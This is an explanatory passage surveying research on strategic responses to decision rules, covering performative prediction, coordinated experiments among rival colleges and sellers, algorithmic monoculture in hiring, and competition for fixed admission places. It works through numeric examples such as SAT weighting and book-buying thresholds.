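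Colleges do have one private reason to agree to a truce. To estimate the best rule, a college also needs rounds in which its rivals' rules stay the same.

The drawbacks of experimenting depend on how the colleges do it. Random rules, as in the simulations, change who gets in and reward features that no college wants to reward. If colleges only scale their usual rules, they admit the same people but have to postpone improvements to those rules. Experiments also burden applicants. If both colleges in the example double their weights, the cost of each student's effort rises from 0.05 to 0.20, while the number of places stays the same.

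Someone also has to set the timetable. *Competitive Demand Learning* (2020) describes such a scheme for sellers, who coordinate their price experiments but otherwise compete. Even sellers who already know how demand responds to prices have to change their prices at the same time as the others. Colleges with nothing left to learn would similarly have to change their rules when the others do.

A platform can coordinate experiments more easily. *Parallel Experimentation in a Competitive Advertising Marketplace* (Lin, Nair and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 16 advertisers and about 22 million users of the Chinese retailer JD.com. The platform randomly decided, separately for each advertiser, which users could see its ads, so each advertiser could compare the effect of its ads with and without a rival's. Where an ad had a statistically significant effect, the main rival's ads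 changed the measured effect by 32% to 122%. A shared application service might be able to organise similar experiments for colleges, though colleges would have to give it control over what applicants see.

### Does coordination help competitors collude?

Vo and colleagues do not discuss whether competition law would let rivals agree on when to change their rules. The closest research is on pricing, where economists worry that learning algorithms can produce the effects of collusion.

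Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the rival's price). If each chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 4. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither gains by changing its price alone. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged 6.

Now suppose their price experiments always coincide. When both raise their prices by 1, each loses one sale instead of two. A seller that can't see the rival's price concludes that its customers are half as sensitive to price as they are, so it charges more. If both keep doing this, their prices end up at 6 without the sellers agreeing on them. Light and Wang (2026) analyse this bias in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* and prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if sellers experiment independently or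 can see all their rivals' prices.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that sellers can end up charging more than the competitive price even when their experiments don't coincide. The sellers try random prices independently for a while, then repeatedly estimate demand from their own past prices and sales and set the price that looks best. If they started with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices move together and end up above it, sometimes as high as a monopoly would charge. Light and Wang's sellers avoid this because they never stop experimenting.

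Synchronised experiments bias a seller's estimate because they make the rival's price, which the estimate omits, move with the seller's own. They correct a college's estimate because the omitted variable is O, and the protocol keeps O's average constant. Everything else the rival does affects the college's results only through features the college can see. The pricing results are therefore a weak argument against coordinated admissions experiments. They matter more for lenders, whose published terms may include interest rates.

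### When people can't choose who judges them

Variety among colleges is a problem partly because students choose between them. Courts, by contrast, often assign defendants to judges at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses this assignment as an instrument for the decision. For this to work, judges must differ in whom they release, the assignment must be independent of hidden factors among people with the same recorded features, and the judge must affect observed outcomes only through the decision.

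Consider defendants whose records look the same. A lenient judge releases 80% of them, and 62% of all those assigned to this judge are released and return to court. For a strict judge, the figures are 50% and 41%. The lenient judge releases 30 more defendants in every hundred, and 21 more return, so the exact formula gives a return rate of

(0.62 − 0.41) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 70%

for the whole group, including defendants whom neither judge would release.

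This is correct only if, across the factors missing from the records, the judge's effect on a defendant's release is uncorrelated with the defendant's chance of returning. The paper proves that the formula requires this condition and acknowledges that it may often fail. Suppose the strict judge releases only people whom the lenient one would also release. The condition then holds if the 20% whom neither releases would return 40% of the time. If they would return only 20% of the time, the true rate is 66%, but the formula still gives 70%.

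Without the condition, the data give only a range for the rate. It is at least 62%, because 62% of the people assigned to the lenient judge are known to return. It is at most 82%, which assumes that everyone that judge detained would have returned. The paper proves that bounds of this kind are as narrow as possible without further assumptions. They are never wider than the share of people the most lenient judge detains.

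Researchers tested the method on 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They assigned the applications at random to ten simulated loan officers and hid the outcomes of those the officers rejected. Both versions of the method had a larger advantage over training on approved loans alone as selection bias grew. The version based on bounds did better than the version based on the exact formula, even when the condition for that formula held, perhaps because the formula divides by an estimate that can be unstable.

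However, the method estimates how people with given features will do, not the effect of changing those features. It also doesn't model people who act strategically. If applicants knew their loan officer in advance, they would prepare for that officer's rule, and two people with the same final features could have started from different baselines. Among people with the same features, the assignment of officers would then depend on hidden factors. Lenders could avoid this by assigning officers only after applicants had submitted their records.

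### Experimenters who avoid one another

Competitors sometimes have a reason to avoid interfering with each other, even without an agreement. Stoica, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Causal Inference from Competing Treatments*, study experimenters who bid for the same subjects, such as advertisers who want to measure an ad's effect when users see it before rival ads. Sometimes a rival reaches a subject first, and each later position weakens the effect by a known factor α.

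An experimenter can correct for this by dividing the measured effect by α, but doing so also multiplies the variance by 1/α². A subject reached in a position where the effect is halved is therefore worth only a quarter as much as one reached first. The total value of a sample is

Σ nᵣαᵣ²,

where nᵣ is the number of subjects reached in position r. For example, 1,000 subjects reached first and 2,000 reached at half strength are worth 1,500 subjects reached first. The best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to this total.

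Stoica and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for experimenters to spend their whole budgets, bid one unit per subject and choose the subjects with the fewest other bids. A second unit on the same subject adds less than a first unit on a new one. If one unit wins a subject half the time, a second raises the chance only to 75%. With 1,000 subjects and two experimenters who can each afford 500, each takes a different half, so they don't interfere with each other.

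The result depends on knowing the factors α. Stoica and colleagues show that experimenters who estimate them from the same data do no better than they would using only the subjects they reached first. A college has no such factor for its rivals, and those rivals change both how students prepare and who enrols. It could still borrow the idea of avoiding competition by experimenting on applicants who apply nowhere else and ranking them separately, provided there are enough of them and the experiment doesn't change which applicants apply only there.

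## Where do competing decision makers end up as each retrains, and who gains?

Few institutions run experiments or coordinate with their rivals. Most periodically train a new rule on the latest data, after people have already responded to the old one. Research on *performative prediction* studies this loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a *distribution map*, which takes a rule θ and gives the data D(θ) that appear once the rule is in use. The data can change even if nobody is gaming the rule. For example, if a navigation app sends every driver down the fastest road, that road becomes slow.

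Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. They call a rule *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same rule. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. An institution can check stability by retraining once, but to check optimality it has to know what data every possible rule would produce.

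A stable rule can still be wrong about causes. For example, retraining almost exactly reproduced the mixed rule in the earlier calculation with two family backgrounds.

### Two colleges with one weight each

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to several decision makers, when each one's data depend on everyone's rules. At a stable equilibrium, each rule is the best one for the data that all the rules produce. At a Nash equilibrium, no decision maker could do better by changing its own rule, even allowing for how the change would affect its data.

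Suppose two colleges predict students' results from the SAT alone. They rescale SAT scores and college results to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and college i predicts θᵢ times the SAT score. If r is the correlation between scores and results, the mean squared error is

1 − 2rθᵢ + θᵢ²,

which is lowest at θᵢ = r. But more weight on the SAT leads some students to prepare more than others, which weakens the correlation:

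r = 0.42 − 0.25(θ₁ + θ₂).

| | Each college's weight | Correlation r | Variation in results explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.28 | 7.8% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| Best for both together | 0.21 | 0.315 | 8.8% |

A college that simply retrains treats the correlation r as fixed, so two colleges that both do this settle where their weight on the SAT equals r. A college that anticipates students' responses chooses a lower weight, because this keeps the SAT more informative. If both colleges anticipate responses, they end up with a weight of 0.24. This outcome is not stable, because a college that went back to simply retraining would find a correlation of 0.30 and raise its weight to 0.30.

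Both colleges predict better at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. They would predict even better at 0.21, but neither has a reason to go that low, because part of the benefit goes to the other college. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare with the social optimum in general.

### When does retraining settle down?

If both colleges start with a weight of 0 and retrain at the same time, their weights go to 0.42, 0.21, 0.315 and 0.2625. The distance from 0.28 halves each round. Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three conditions:

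- With the data held fixed, the decision makers' losses curve upward by at least α. (The exact condition, strong monotonicity, applies to all the losses jointly.)
- The slope of decision maker i's loss changes by at most βᵢ per unit of change in the data.
- Decision maker i's data shift by at most εᵢ per unit of change in everyone's rules.

If

ρ = √(Σ(βᵢεᵢ/α)²)

is less than 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. The guarantee for Nash equilibria is more demanding. It requires ρ to be below ½ and adds a further condition on how the data respond.

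In the example, ρ is 0.5. If n colleges each weakened the correlation as much as each of these two does, ρ would be n/4. Four colleges that retrained together would alternate forever between weights of 0.42 and 0, and with five the swings would grow. Farina and Perdomo (2026) remark in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of players increases. But this depends on whether each new college adds to the pressure on students. If students divided the same total attention among more colleges, ρ would stay at 0.5.

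Retraining can lead to worse outcomes than cycles. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds predicting a price, and whose forecasts push it in the opposite direction. Each forecaster divides a total weight of 1 among the features and adjusts the weights a little every round, at a learning rate η. L is the forecasters' combined influence on the outcome.

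Piliouras and Yu prove that the weights converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions hold. They also prove that with two features that are not too strongly correlated and any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. Chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Every new forecaster adds to L, so under these conditions, adding enough forecasters will cause chaos however small their fixed learning rate is.

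In a 2022 simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to about 1.00, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. According to the paper's formula, weights that start near 0.7 settle there only if η is below about 0.032. However, forecasts in this model change the outcome but not the features, so the model fits financial markets better than admissions.

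### Stability under weaker assumptions

Decision makers can rarely calculate ρ because they don't know how people will respond. In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) replace each decision maker's βᵢ and εᵢ with one number that decision makers can estimate as they retrain. It measures how much the slope of that decision maker's loss changes when everyone's rules change. If the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers is less than α, retraining converges to a stable equilibrium.

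If α is too small, the algorithm adjusts the losses to increase it. Suppose the four colleges that alternated between 0.42 and 0 each added a penalty of θᵢ² to their squared error. Each would then set its weight to half the correlation, and all four would converge to 0.14, rather than the stable weight of 0.21 without the penalty. In this case, the lower weight also makes the rule more accurate because it keeps the SAT more informative.

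Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how the data respond. This matters because responses can be abrupt. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme case, a school helps a student if its forecast is 0.5 or less, students who get help always graduate, and the others never do. A student with a forecast of 0 then graduates and one with a forecast of 1 drops out, so no single forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

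Decision makers may be unable to find a stable rule even if one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1, and no efficient method is known for PPAD-complete problems.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by studying a mixture of rules. The *regret* of a learning method is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose losses are bounded and every decision maker uses a deterministic method whose average regret shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture of rules from all T rounds then approaches stability. Averaged over those rounds, no fixed rule would lower any decision maker's expected loss on the same data by more than the largest average regret. This bound shrinks roughly like 1/T if losses are strongly convex, and like 1/√T if they are only convex.

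When losses are strongly convex, one such method is to retrain on all past data instead of just the latest round. This stops the four colleges' cycle immediately. After using weights of 0 and 0.42, they have seen correlations of 0.42 and 0, which average to the stable weight of 0.21.

The guarantee is limited, though, because it compares rules only on the data that actually appeared. A college might still have done better with a different rule, because students would have responded differently to it. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case, stable solutions have the highest performative risk of all. The mixture also covers all the colleges' rules jointly, so reproducing it again takes coordination, because the colleges would have to pick the same past round at random and all publish their rules from that round.

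Real colleges also estimate their rules from limited samples. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, prove that under conditions like those of Narang and colleagues, the estimated rules in each round are approximately normally distributed around the rules that unlimited data would give. This result can be used to build confidence intervals, and under further conditions no regular method is more precise in large samples. Errors carry over between rounds because each round's estimates shape the next round's data. In the two-college example, if each college draws its own sample, the variance of its weight ends up about 17% larger than it would be from one round's sampling error alone.

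Zhang and colleagues have a similar result for the Nash equilibrium. Their result relies on a fitted model of how the data respond. If that model is wrong, the intervals are for the equilibrium it implies, which may differ from the true one. Neither kind of interval covers the causal coefficients.

### Providers that compete on accuracy

Whether people benefit from competition depends partly on what they want from a decision maker. In *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), users want correct predictions about themselves. Each user picks at random among the providers whose prediction is right, and picks no provider if all are wrong. Welfare is the share of users who get a correct prediction.

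With two providers, a provider's market share is

½ × (share of users it gets right + share that it alone gets right).

Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 users. If both providers use it, each gets 40 users and 20 go without. If one provider then switches to a model that is right for only 70 users, including 15 whom the first model gets wrong, its share rises to 42.5, its rival's rises to 52.5, and only 5 users go without. The switch to a less accurate model benefits both providers and the users as a group.

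Einav and Rosenfeld prove that if two providers choose from the same set of models and start with the same one, competition leaves neither of them worse off, and welfare doesn't fall. At equilibrium, neither provider has more than two-thirds of the market they share. Einav and Rosenfeld also show that a provider can find its best response with ordinary training methods, weighting each user by 1/(1 + number of rivals that predict correctly for that user).

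The experiments used records of US criminal defendants (the COMPAS datasets) and census data about income. All providers started with the most accurate model and then took turns retraining. The table gives the results for linear models, which took at most two rounds to converge.

| Dataset | Rise in welfare, 2 providers | Rise in welfare, 6 providers |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, arrest | 28.2% | 50.2% |
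| COMPAS, violent crime | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| Census income | 17.3% | 23.2% |

With two providers, the one that moved last usually gained a larger share, but with three or more, moving first was better. In one market with three providers, the first mover took the largest share, 36%, with a model that was right for fewer than half of all users.

These gains partly reflect how Einav and Rosenfeld measure welfare. If the answer is yes or no, and one provider always predicts yes while another always predicts no, every user gets a correct prediction from one of them, although neither has learned anything. Users benefit only if they can tell which provider is right. Einav and Rosenfeld acknowledge that their results rely on open models and users making well-informed choices. The results also don't carry over directly to admissions or lending, where applicants usually want to be accepted whether or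 not the prediction is accurate.

### When better models make people worse off

Even in this market, better models can reduce welfare. Suppose new data give both providers a model that is right for 90 of the 100 users. The model that is right for 70 might be right for 8 of the other 10, but switching to it would earn a provider only 39 users instead of 45. Both therefore keep the better model, and 10 users get no accurate prediction, compared with 5 before. Einav and Rosenfeld found the same pattern on the COMPAS arrest data with two providers. Welfare was at its maximum of 1 when the models used only two features but fell to 0.84 when they used all of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues had reported in 2024 that better data representations can lower welfare in a related model of competition.

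Other models also predict losses. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Taitler and Ben-Porat that generative AI can reduce overall welfare on platforms that depend on human contributions. They compare this effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

Decision makers can also end up worse off when they all buy the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan named this situation *algorithmic monoculture* in a 2021 paper. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that welfare can fall even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative the firms have, because the firms' errors become correlated.

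In a small example, two good candidates and one poor one apply to two firms. The firms hire one person each, in random order, so the second chooses from the two who are left. Each firm's own interviewers rank the poor candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. A vendor's algorithm is more accurate, ranking the poor candidate first 10% of the time, second 45% and last 45%. Neither method favours one good candidate over the other.

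- If both firms use their own interviewers, the first firm hires the poor candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm does so 40% of the time, because it sometimes ranks the poor candidate just behind the person already hired. Overall, one of them hires the poor candidate 52% of the time.
- If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. That includes the poor candidate 55% of the time.

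Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses interviewers, adopting the algorithm cuts a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate from 26% to 18%. If its rival uses the algorithm, the chance falls from 28% to 27.5%. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 27.5% chance of hiring the weak candidate, up from 26% when both used interviewers.

### Rejected everywhere

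For applicants, the main worry about monoculture is that one error can shut them out of every job. If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, about one applicant in 10,000 gets ten rejections. If all ten use the same model for the same kind of job, 40% of applicants do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore proposes training models to reduce the chance that they all fail the same person. It finds that this requires additional data, because rerunning the same algorithm on the same sample helps little.

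When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture can change who is left without one, but not how many people are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out a moral objection by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that takes this into account. She argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the system if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlated rankings make matching more efficient, but can increase inequality if the correlation is stronger for one group than for another.

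Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement so far in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened all of them. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends those whose play is similar enough to that of current employees. The vendor reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so different models often evaluate the same person on the same data. Some employers also shared a model, as 42 models served more than one employer.

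On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had rejected applications independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendation, but 10% received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, the expected figure was about 0.02% and the actual figure was 4%.

Bommasani and colleagues also had the vendor score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But in simulations where people applied to jobs related to their actual choices, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

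It is less clear how much of this is due to the shared vendor. Some applicants are stronger than others, so even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the same people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections looked independent across employers. But the researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would produce correlated rejections. A better test would follow the same real applicants across employers that use different vendors. The data also don't include job performance, so they can't show how many rejections were mistakes.

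The study's evidence on race doesn't depend on that comparison. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact if a group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications combined, no group's rate fell below 80% of the highest group's. But 10.6% of individual positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

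Employers that screen résumés with large language models may face a milder version of the problem if they choose different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If ten firms each ranked applicants at random, about 6% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 75% if all the firms shared one ranking. Somewhat more applicants got no interview when firms all used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random, but these differences were fairly small compared with the effect of all firms using the same model.

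These hiring studies assume that applicants' features are fixed. If applicants respond to the rule, a shared rule also concentrates their effort on what it rewards. A shared rule that rewards study can lead students to improve more than varied rules would, as when both colleges in the earlier example rewarded grades. But if the shared rule rewards only test preparation, students have no reason to study for another college.

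## What changes when people differ, misjudge the rule or compete for places?

Most of the results so far assume that people know the rule, respond to it optimally and all find a given change equally hard. The simulations generated people's responses from these assumptions, so they could not test them, and there is little evidence about real people.

### A field experiment in Nairobi

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built an app that imitates these apps and installed it on the phones of volunteers in Nairobi. According to an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), 1,557 people took part in the experiment, which was running in 2019. Participants got new challenges from week to week.

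Some challenges rewarded a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent after 6pm. The researchers drew the size of the reward at random and sometimes made it negative. Other challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that the participant had a high income. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula behind the guess and sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn.

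People changed their behaviour most where change was easy. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates how hard dozens of behaviours are to change. By these estimates, a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only 2 more calls and receive 1 more.

The estimates come from a model like the one used here, in which features move in proportion to the weights. In effect, the researchers ran the first stage of the instrument method on real people, and the results support its premise that published weights move features. The experiment provides little evidence on side effects, such as studying that also raises SAT scores, because the researchers set the effect of each reward on other behaviours to zero.

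Participants also differed widely in how easily they could change their behaviour, mostly for reasons the researchers could not observe. This is a problem for mean-shift regression, which relies on everyone responding alike.

When participants saw the formula, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by 17% on average, compared with 6% for rules trained to anticipate manipulation. This supports training rules that way, though the benefit depends on what the rule predicts. In the fitted model, disclosing a standard rule raises its typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 when it predicts income, but only from $4.97 to $4.99 when it predicts intelligence.

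Sending texts doesn't make anyone richer or cleverer, so every response to these guesses was gaming. The evidence on whether people improve when a rule rewards improvement is less direct. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Grau, which found that admissions policies affect how hard high-school students work. It also cites reports that when colleges made tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

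So the effort conversion matrix E can change in response to a rule. Methods that draw weights at random should still work, since the costs people face this year depend on past weights, not on this year's draw. But a rule that looks best in a series of one-year trials may do worse as a permanent policy, once tutors and prices have adjusted to it.

### Why there is no crowd at the cut-off

In the yes-or-no game, when the college admits homes with more than 149 books, every home that starts with 101 to 149 buys just enough to reach 150, so no home is left with 101 to 149. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that fully rational responses to a yes-or-no rule leave a jump in the data unless the rule changes nothing.

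Real data often show no such jump. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite credit scores from 2003 that run smoothly through 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, and a study of Yelp ratings that found no significant jump at the points where restaurants gain half a star. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs, but only because teachers raised scores that fell just short while grading. The jumps disappeared after a 2012 grading reform. The credit evidence is the least clear, because lenders use different cut-offs and also consider other information. Still, students and borrowers apparently can't control their features precisely enough to land exactly on a cut-off.

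Whether every family responds to the rule affects what happens when the college retrains it. If every family responds, the college has no reason to change its threshold of 149, because no home has between 101 and 149 books. But if a few families never hear of the rule, and some of them have 120 books and children who do well, retraining lowers the threshold to 100. Families with as few as 52 books then buy enough to reach 100, and the college has to raise the threshold again.

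Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable rules no longer exist in this model if any share of people, however small, fails to respond. Narang and colleagues assume that the data change smoothly with the rule, so their stable equilibria still exist. Farina and Perdomo's mixture of past rules also still works, because it requires no assumption about how people respond.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead that each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ + ξ, where ξ is random and averages zero. Some families aim for 140 books and fall short, while others aim for 160, so the crowd at 150 spreads out and stable rules exist again. A college that allows for such errors also sets a less extreme threshold. Within a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, assuming full rationality leads to the rule with the highest social burden.

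Random errors about the rule change the linear model's results less. Effort becomes Eᵀ(θ + ξ), where ξ is the student's error about the weights θ. This still averages Eᵀθ, so average improvement and the instrument method's estimates stay the same when the college sees everyone's outcomes. But if students' errors about each weight of the mixed rule (0.4, 0.3) have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average cost of effort rises from 0.125 to 0.165 with no increase in average improvement.

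Errors that all go in the same direction are harder to ignore. *Beyond Rational Illusion* takes three such errors from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and give too much weight to small chances.

If buying books feels twice as costly to families as it is, they buy at most 24. A college with a threshold of 149 then turns away every child whose home started with 101 to 125 books, although those children would have done well. The paper calls this *over-defence*. The result is *under-defence* if families instead behave as though a place were worth 3 rather than 2, because they then buy up to 74 books and children from homes that started with only 76 get in.

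Raising the threshold can still help in both cases, but the college can't work out the right amount from prices alone. A continuous score is less sensitive to this kind of bias. If every cost feels twice as large, everyone makes half the effort, but the rule that most improves outcomes keeps the same relative weights.

### Does secrecy help?

A decision maker that worries about gaming could hide its rule, but the benefit was modest in Nairobi. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a decision maker there would lose less than 8% of its predictive performance if it disclosed its rules and adapted them accordingly.

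That figure applies to rules that really are secret, because the researchers never hid the formula for an outcome from participants who had already seen that formula. Real applicants can learn from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts δ times as much as the one that followed it. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − δ), which is ten if δ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. Both results describe worst cases for deterministic methods, so hiding the rule might add far fewer mistakes for a typical lender.

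A decision maker can also disclose part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who have beliefs about which of several rules is in use. The decision maker can truthfully tell them that some of these rules are not in use. For example, suppose the college admits children whose homes have more than 120 books, and children do well if their homes start with more than 100.

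| Thresholds that families think equally likely | Most books worth buying to reach 121 | Homes that get in | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 49 | 72 or more | Admits 72 to 100 |
| 120, 160 | 24 | 97 or more | Admits 97 to 100 |
| 120, 160, 200, 240 | 12 | 109 or more | Rejects 101 to 108 |

If homes are spread evenly, the college makes the fewest mistakes when it narrows the possibilities to two. Qualified families then know enough to risk the small purchase they need, but most unqualified families would have to spend more than the chance of admission is worth. The college could avoid all mistakes by publishing a threshold of 149, but a family that starts with 101 books would then have to buy 49 instead of 20.

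Cohen and colleagues show that partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure, even when the decision maker has chosen the best rule to publish. However, finding the best set of rules to disclose is NP-hard if people's beliefs can take any form. Cohen and colleagues also describe work by Bechavod and others in which people learn about a hidden rule from the results of people like themselves. Groups with less access to these results can end up worse off, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's point that secrecy favours insiders. The argument against complete secrecy is therefore better supported than the assumption that a decision maker should disclose everything.

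### A bar that rises with the applicants

When the number of places is fixed, the score an applicant needs for admission depends on what the other applicants do. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study a college that scores applicants using the same weights every year and admits a fixed share of them. Students see last year's threshold and prepare for it. The college sets this year's threshold at the level that fills its places. In equilibrium, the threshold students prepare for is also the one that fills the places.

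Suppose all applicants would average 1200 on the SAT without preparation, luck on the day has a standard deviation of 100 points, and there are places for 30%. A place is worth 1, and raising the expected score by d hundred points costs ½d². Students prepare until another point costs as much as the extra chance of admission is worth, which gives

d = φ(s − d),

where s is the expected threshold in hundreds of points above 1200 and φ is the standard normal density.

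| Year | Threshold students expect | Gain from preparation | Threshold that fills the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone prepares | – | 0 | 1252 |
| 1 | 1252 | 40 | 1292 |
| 2 | 1292 | 34 | 1286 |
| 3 | 1286 | 35 | 1287 |

The threshold settles at 1287. Everyone then scores 35 points higher on average but still has a 30% chance of admission. Each student spends 0.06 on preparation for a 30% chance at a place worth 1, so the competition uses up a fifth of the value of the places. Only preparation that teaches something useful could make up for this loss.

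Enough luck keeps the process stable. Without any, applicants would prepare for any threshold within reach and give up once it moved out of reach, so there might be no equilibrium. Sahoo and Wager prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if the variance of luck is above about 0.24/α, and that yearly adjustment leads to it if the variance is above about 0.48/α. Here α measures how steeply the cost of effort curves upward for the applicants whose costs curve least. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example, α and the variance are both 1, so both conditions hold.

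If preparation in the example costs half of the students twice as much, their chance of admission falls to about 26.5% and the other students' chance rises to about 33.5%. The two groups would have had the same chance if nobody had prepared. Liu and colleagues' result that competition leaves the order of applicants unchanged therefore depends on everyone having the same costs.

To find good weights, the college has to know how changing them affects results, both directly and by moving the threshold. Sahoo and Wager estimate both effects by making small random changes to the rule for each applicant that average out. In the December 2023 version of the paper, they tested this on simulated students based on a US survey of 14,915 people who were in eighth grade in 1988. The college had places for 30% of applicants and wanted the students it admitted to stay enrolled as long as possible.

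| What the method took into account | Months enrolled, averaged over all applicants |
|---|---|
| Limited places only | 4.02 |
| Responses only | 5.10 |
| Both | 5.95 |

The best rule did well by favouring richer students, who tended to stay enrolled longer. It favoured them by putting a lot of weight on grades, which the simulation assumed richer students could raise more easily. Effort in this model doesn't change how anyone does at college, so the rule was using students' unequal ability to raise their grades to predict who would stay. The general conclusion that a college should anticipate responses still holds, but doing so can make admissions more unequal.

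### Advice that everyone follows

Rising thresholds also undermine the advice that institutions give to rejected applicants. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, calculate the least effort that would get one applicant accepted if nobody else changed. If the applicant's score is Δ below the threshold, and w is the total length of the weights on features they can change, the cost is

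Δ² / (2w²).

An applicant who is twice as far from the threshold needs four times the effort to reach it. Halving the weights on changeable features also quadruples the effort.

Yang and Zhu then let all rejected applicants follow the advice they receive at once. The college picks a new rule each round, with weights proportional to the average features of the applicants it selects. Suppose four people compete for two places. They can raise their test scores but not their grades, and the first rule gives grades a weight of 0.8 and test scores a weight of 0.6.

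| Applicant | Grades | Test | Score under first rule | Test after advice | Score under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.40, selected | 3.0 | 5.33, selected |
| B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.60, selected | 3.0 | 4.68 |
| C | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.30 | 4.0 | 4.99 |
| D | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 5.0 | 5.30, selected |

C and D both raise their test scores just enough to reach the old threshold of 4.60. The college now selects A and D, and because D is strong on the test, the new rule is (0.65, 0.80). The threshold rises to 5.30. C did exactly what the college advised but is 0.31 below the new threshold. B has lost a place even though B's scores did not fall.

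In the example, a newcomer is selected, but Yang and Zhu emphasise how gaps can persist. The applicants selected first determine what the others have to work on, and improvement slows as people approach the highest possible test score. If the rule comes to depend only on features that nobody can change, the remaining applicants have no way to get selected.

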